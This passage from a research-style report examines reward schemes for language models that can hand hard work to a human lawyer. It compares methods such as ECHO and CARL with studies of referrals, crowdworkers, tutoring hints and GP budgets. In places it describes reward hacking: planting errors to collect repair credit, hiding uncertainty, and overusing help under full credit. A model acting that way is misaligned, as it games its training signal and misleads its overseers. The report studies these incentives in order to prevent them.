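ECHO limits the credit for repairing a self-made error to

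repair credit ≤ η × penalty for making the error,

where η is at most 1. With a penalty of 0.3 and η = 0.5, the repair earns at most 0.15, so making and repairing the error loses at least 0.15. This removes the incentive to plant mistakes and fix them, which a bonus for improvement can create.

The limit on η also depends on the training algorithm, which clips each update to keep the model from changing too much at once. Clipping can shrink the effect of a penalty relative to that of a credit. Diao and colleagues show that, with a clipping limit of 20%, η must be at most two-thirds to guarantee that repairing one's own error never produces a net gain within an update. The guarantee also depends on the judge assigning blame correctly.

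They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and ECHO scored highest on five of six tool-use benchmarks at each size. On one benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 9.51 points higher with ECHO than with the final reward alone, and 2.77 points higher than with a penalty on only the first error. The evidence for the cap on repair credit is weaker. When the researchers removed each of the four components in turn, removing the cap reduced performance the least. Perhaps the models seldom learned to gain reward by making mistakes and then repairing them.

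At the contract firm, the lawyer makes the repair, so the model has no repair credit to limit. ECHO's penalty for the original error would still be useful, because it remains after the repair. In the example with the two letters, a penalty of more than 0.2 for choosing the wrong letter would outweigh the extra reward from the rescue.

### Crediting each segment for the change it makes

Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, avoid labelling errors altogether. Their method, CARL, trains language models to use a search engine and a Python interpreter, again with no expert involved. It divides each run into segments, such as writing a search, extracting the useful part of the result and giving the final answer. A critic estimates V, the chance that the final answer will be right, at each boundary. A segment's credit is

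V after the segment − V before it,

except that the actual result, 1 or 0, replaces the last estimate. A useful search raises V and earns positive credit. An unnecessary search on an easy question leaves V almost unchanged and earns almost none.

The critic learns from the model's own runs, so it reflects what that model can do unaided. Given one question the 7-billion-parameter model could answer without tools and one it couldn't, the critic ranked them correctly 93% of the time.

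On questions the model could answer alone, CARL used a tool 38.6% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the strongest baseline. It was more accurate on these questions, at 87.0% against 77.2%, and still used tools on 97.8% of the questions that needed them. Across three sets of search questions, CARL beat the best baseline by 6.7 points with the 7-billion-parameter model and by 9.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter one.

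The methods in those comparisons differ in several ways, but another experiment tested the credit rule more directly. Kumar, Wu and Suley kept the segments the same but credited each one with everything that followed it, instead of only the change it made. The smaller model's average score on five benchmarks fell from 48.0 to 40.9. Under that rule, a segment's credit is the final result minus V at its start, so even a bad segment can't receive negative credit if the run succeeds.

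Segments of a failed run can't receive positive credit either. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), when a run ended in a wrong answer, the shared reward also penalised the tool calls that had worked and the attempts to recover from those that hadn't. Failed runs tended to contain more text for calling tools, so training discouraged it overall. As training continued, fewer calls ran successfully, and accuracy fell below that of a model trained without tools. Correcting the credit and replaying successful calls raised average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 4.61 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.61 for a 3-billion-parameter one.

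A contract model could learn to hide its uncertainty in the same way. If it rightly asks for the lawyer's help and the job later fails for another reason, a shared reward trains it to ask less often.

CARL's rule should carry over to jobs with a lawyer, but only if the critic estimates the right probability of success. In the example with the two letters, suppose the wrong one leads to a correct summary only 20% of the time without the lawyer's help. The table compares a critic that estimates the model's chance of succeeding alone with one trained on runs in which the lawyer always steps in.

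| Steps | Credit if V assumes no rescue | Credit if V assumes a rescue |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2: model finds the main agreement | 0 | 0 |
| 3–4: model relies on the wrong letter | −0.25 | +0.10 |
| 5–6: lawyer finds the right letter | +0.70 | 0 |
| 7–8: model writes a correct summary | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The model picks each letter half the time, so V starts at 0.45 without rescues and 0.80 with them. After the wrong letter, V falls to 0.20 without rescues but rises to 0.90 with them. A critic that accounts for rescues would therefore give the wrong letter a credit of +0.10. It would give the right letter −0.10, because the model then has to finish alone.

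The firm could train the critic on jobs where it withholds review. If the model itself asked for the lawyer's help, the firm would also subtract the review cost c from the credit for asking. That credit would then average h − c − p, which matches the organisation's rule.

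## Evidence from people who can pass hard work to an expert

People also choose between working on a hard case, passing it to an expert and hiding their doubts. Economists and education researchers have studied this choice among lawyers, online workers, students and doctors. Some of their findings may not apply to models, because people also respond to fatigue, reputation and professional norms, which a reward function doesn't include unless a developer adds them.

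### Paying for both effort and referral

Garicano and Santos, in *Referrals* (2004), model a worker who studies a case and then either handles it or passes it to someone more skilled. Only that worker knows the case's value, and whoever handles it puts in effort that nobody else can see.

Suppose a junior lawyer is 60% as skilled as an expert. A case produces skill × effort × size, and effort e costs e²/2, as in the paper's examples. The expert could earn 1.15 by doing something else. The table gives the most each lawyer can gain from a case.

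| Who handles the case | Small case (size 1.4) | Large case (size 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Expert, less the 1.15 forgone | −0.17 | 0.85 |

The expert should take only the large cases. The junior won't give those up for a fixed referral price below 0.72, but at 0.72 the junior refers the small cases too. If three-quarters of cases are small, the average case is worth less than 0.1 to the expert, so the expert won't pay 0.72 and the large cases stay with the junior.

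The junior could take a share of the proceeds instead, which makes it less attractive to pass off a small case as a large one. But an expert who keeps only three-quarters of the proceeds puts in only three-quarters of the optimal effort. Garicano and Santos prove that if large cases are valuable enough, deals made case by case break down and juniors keep the large cases. Partners who agree in advance to share the income from every case can do better, because the junior gains less by holding on to a case. But sharing sometimes also makes the junior work less on the cases the junior should keep.

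They illustrate the conflict with the accounting firm Andersen, whose auditors came across consulting work. At first, auditors and consultants shared all income equally, so auditors readily passed the work on, but consultants had little reason to work hard. From 1988, the more profitable side paid 15% of its income to the other. An auditor could then keep a job and bring in all its income, or pass it on and bring in 15%. Auditors began keeping jobs, and in 1998 the consultants sought arbitration to split the firm. This is one firm's history, so it does not test the model.

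The auditors' choice resembles a model's choice when assisted success earns 15% of full reward. But the contract firm has an easier sorting problem than Andersen, because it wants the model to hand over the contracts that would earn the model the least reward. Garicano and Santos show that a fixed price works in that situation, as when an expert passes minor cases down to a junior.

The difficulty would return if contracts differed in value and every handoff earned the same reward. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being right on each of two contracts, one worth 1 and the other worth 5, and any handoff earns 0.8. The model hands off the small contract and keeps the large one, which earns it 2 on average. A lawyer who is always right would have added 3 to the large contract and 0.6 to the small one. Crediting the corrected summary at its full value, minus a fixed amount, solves this.

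When two lawyers share a payment, the junior's share reduces the expert's, so the expert has less reason to put in effort. This problem doesn't apply to model training in the same way. A training reward is only a number, and the firm can credit the model for a corrected summary without cutting the lawyer's pay. The model's own effort remains a problem, and blended credit still has to balance that effort against the reward for handing off.

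### Crowdworkers who see a reference answer

Companies that need labelled data often pay people online to answer many short questions. *No Oops, You Won't Do It Again* (Shah and Zhou, 2016) proposes that each worker answer first, then see a reference answer and choose whether to switch. The reference might come from other workers and can be wrong.

Paying only for the final answer would give corrected answers full credit. Suppose a question has two options and the reference is right 90% of the time. One worker guesses, and another works hard enough to be right 80% of the time. Both switch whenever the reference disagrees with them. The last column gives their average pay if a right answer reached by switching earns half as much as one that was right from the start.

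| First answer | Final answers right | Pay for final answer only | Half pay after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 90% | 0.90 | 0.675 |
| Careful work | 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Half pay gives the worker a reason to try at the first stage, and it means the worker should switch only if the reference is more than two-thirds likely to be right. Shah and Zhou's scheme also sets this threshold above one half. In their reply to referees at ICML, the conference that published the work, they note that copying is easy and that workers are biased towards it.

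Their payment rule is more elaborate than half pay. It scores workers on both their first answer and any switch, using test questions with known answers that the requester mixes in at random. When the bar for switching is above one half, no rule can guarantee an honest first answer from someone who is nearly undecided, so the scheme guarantees honesty only when a worker's confidence in one option is far enough above 50%.

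Many payment rules meet this weaker standard. Shah and Zhou add a "no free lunch" condition, under which a worker who answers arbitrarily and then fixes the answers from the reference receives no payment. Only one rule meets both requirements and keeps the undecided range as narrow as possible. The guarantee holds for any source of reference answers, but it assumes that workers maximise their expected pay and can't recognise the test questions.

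Shah and Zhou tested self-correction only in simulations, in which five workers who could correct themselves outperformed nine who couldn't. An ICML referee objected that the simulations never used the payment rule. Shah and Zhou assumed an error rate for the first stage and a lower one for the second, so the simulations can't show whether the rule would keep real workers honest.

*An Empirical Study on Short- and Long-Term Effects of Self-Correction* (Kobayashi, Morita and colleagues, 2018) tested the two-stage task on 196 workers, who identified similar-looking birds in photos. Everyone earned about $1 for finishing, regardless of accuracy. At the second stage, half of the workers could only reconsider their answers, while the other half also saw an answer from one of the best performers in the first half.

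Accuracy rose at the second stage only for workers who saw a reference. Their first answers were about as accurate as the other group's, so there was no sign that expecting help made them careless. They also improved on later tests without a reference, while the other group didn't. The researchers excluded 26 workers who scored 25% or less on one of those later tests, and some of them may have stopped trying. But 12 of them had seen references and 14 hadn't, so excluding them probably didn't hide much carelessness caused by the help.

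These workers averaged over 80% on the first test even though accuracy earned them nothing extra. Interest, habit or concern for their standing on the site may have kept them working. A model rewarded equally for every answer would get no training signal from that reward, so this result offers little reassurance about a model trained with full credit.

Scoring the first answer does carry over, in the form of grading drafts. The contract firm could get the grades by mixing in old contracts with known summaries. But test questions alone aren't enough. Yin and colleagues prove that their result about the rising cost of human effort also covers schemes that pay for accurate final answers on test questions, because a good AI helper usually gets those questions right.

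Workers in the crowdsourcing scheme can't choose whether the requester provides a reference, so they make no decision comparable to handing a case to an expert. The scheme therefore offers no evidence about feigned uncertainty.

### Students who click through hints

Students using tutoring software can decide when to ask for help. The software often gives hints in stages, and the last one tells the student exactly what to do. LearnLab's *Help abuse*, a page from a learning-research centre, describes students who click through the early hints too fast to read them, study the last one and then enter what it tells them.

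LearnLab reports that Aleven and colleagues (2006) found hint abuse in 36% of students' actions in one unit of a geometry tutor, or 14% if a rapid run of requests counts as one action. A developer who measures or charges for a model's requests must also decide what counts as one request. A fee per request discourages long runs of questions, while a fee per contract lets the model ask more questions after the first without a further charge.

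Other students avoid help they need. LearnLab's *The Help Tutor Roll Aleven McLaren* lists beliefs that could explain this, including that hints always lower a student's skill level, that an error is better than a hint and that only weak people ask for help. It also lists the belief that a right answer means the goal has been achieved, which could lead a student to click through hints. These beliefs are the researchers' educated guesses, inferred from records of students' actions.

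Students using the same software can make opposite mistakes because they care about different things: some avoid asking for help, while others click through the hints. A model has no classmates to impress and is trained under a single reward rule. If it avoids asking, the likely causes are a large penalty for asking, a grader that misses errors, or a habit from before this training, perhaps picked up from human writing. Clicking through hints is a closer parallel, since giving a model full credit for expert-corrected outputs rewards the same behaviour.

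Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Millionaire*, reduced the bonus of workers who used hints on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They warn that even skilled workers would overuse free hints. A right answer on a test question leaves the bonus unchanged if the worker didn't use a hint, and multiplies it by about 0.62, at the setting they used, if the worker did. A wrong answer on any test question reduces the bonus to zero.

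The researchers want workers to take a hint when they are less than about 69% sure, but the discount for using one looks too steep for that. A hint that makes a worker certain is worth 0.62, so it raises expected pay only if the worker was less than 62% sure. A hint that leaves the worker 75% sure is worth 0.46, less than the 0.5 expected from guessing between two options at random. A worker who maximized expected pay would therefore sometimes hide uncertainty and guess.

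When recognising a bridge, naming dog breeds and transcribing speech, workers with priced hints gave more right answers than workers with no hints or workers who could skip questions. Workers who could skip left 26% of the bridge questions, 42% of the dog questions and 70% of the speech clips unanswered. Those with hints left less than 1% of the bridge and dog questions and 25% of the speech clips unanswered. The comparison didn't include free hints, so it can't show how much charging for hints reduced their use.

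Once hints had a price, the number a worker used also indicated something about their skill. Han and colleagues gave more weight to the workers who used the fewest hints and less to those who used the most. In a vote among five workers, this weighting cut the error rate from 38.3% to 30.0% on the bridge task, but only from 12.5% to 12.0% on the dog task. A model's handoffs could also indicate its skill if each one reduced its reward by a suitable amount, but not if it received full credit for expert-corrected outputs.

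The all-or-nothing bonus would work poorly for training a model. A worker who has an 80% chance of getting each of ten test questions right unaided earns the bonus only about 11% of the time. A person can read the payment rule and work out what to do, but a model in training has to learn from the rewards it receives, and most would be zero.

### Family doctors who stopped paying for referrals

English family doctors, or general practitioners (GPs), act as gatekeepers to hospital care. Under the fundholding scheme, which ran from 1991 to 1999, a practice could choose to hold a budget for certain kinds of planned surgery and keep any money left over. The practice didn't pay for emergency admissions or other planned ones. Practices outside the scheme didn't pay for any admissions.

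When the government abolished fundholding, the practices that had been paying for these operations no longer had to. Dusheiko, Gravelle and colleagues (2006) used this change as a natural experiment in *The effect of financial incentives on gatekeeping doctors*. Their data covered more than 7,000 practices between 1997 and 2001, according to a blog summary of the study (Healthcare Economist, 2006).

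The researchers compared the change in admissions at former fundholders with the change at other practices. If admissions had risen by 6% at the first group and 2% at the second, for example, they would attribute the extra 4 percentage points to the end of the scheme. This comparison removes fixed differences between the groups and any trend they share. As a further check, they subtracted the same difference for admissions that fundholders had never paid for, in case something else had changed at those practices.

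Abolishing fundholding led to 4.9% more of the admissions that fundholders had paid for when the researchers used other planned admissions as the comparison, and 3.5% more when they used emergencies. A practice that had sent 100 patients a year for these operations would therefore have sent about four or five more.

The practices had chosen to become fundholders, so a simple comparison with the others would have been misleading. An earlier version of the study, *The Effects of Budgets on Doctors Behaviour* (2003), estimates that the incentive cut fundholders' planned admissions by 3.3% and explained 57% of the gap between the two groups. Attributing the whole gap to the incentive would have overstated its effect by about three-quarters. Comparing two existing models, one trained with a review fee and one without, could mislead in the same way if the models have other differences.

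The rise in admissions doesn't show which rate was better for patients. Some of the extra operations may have been unnecessary, or the budgets may have discouraged operations that patients needed. To find out, researchers would need to know how much each patient stood to gain, just as the contract firm must know p to judge a handoff rate.

Dusheiko, Gravelle and colleagues (2007), in *The impact of budgets for gatekeeping physicians on patient satisfaction*, used a later survey of 4,441 patients at 60 practices in the last year of fundholding. They found that fundholders' patients were less satisfied with opening hours and with their GP's knowledge of their medical history. Neither complaint shows that doctors withheld referrals, and opening hours have little to do with referrals.

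Removing the penalty for handing off work should make a trained model hand off more too, but the size of the effect will probably differ. A doctor may refer a patient out of professional duty even when the practice has to pay, and may hesitate to refer one who doesn't need it even when referral is free. A model trained only on reward has no such restraint, and under full credit Fang and colleagues' small models requested help every time.
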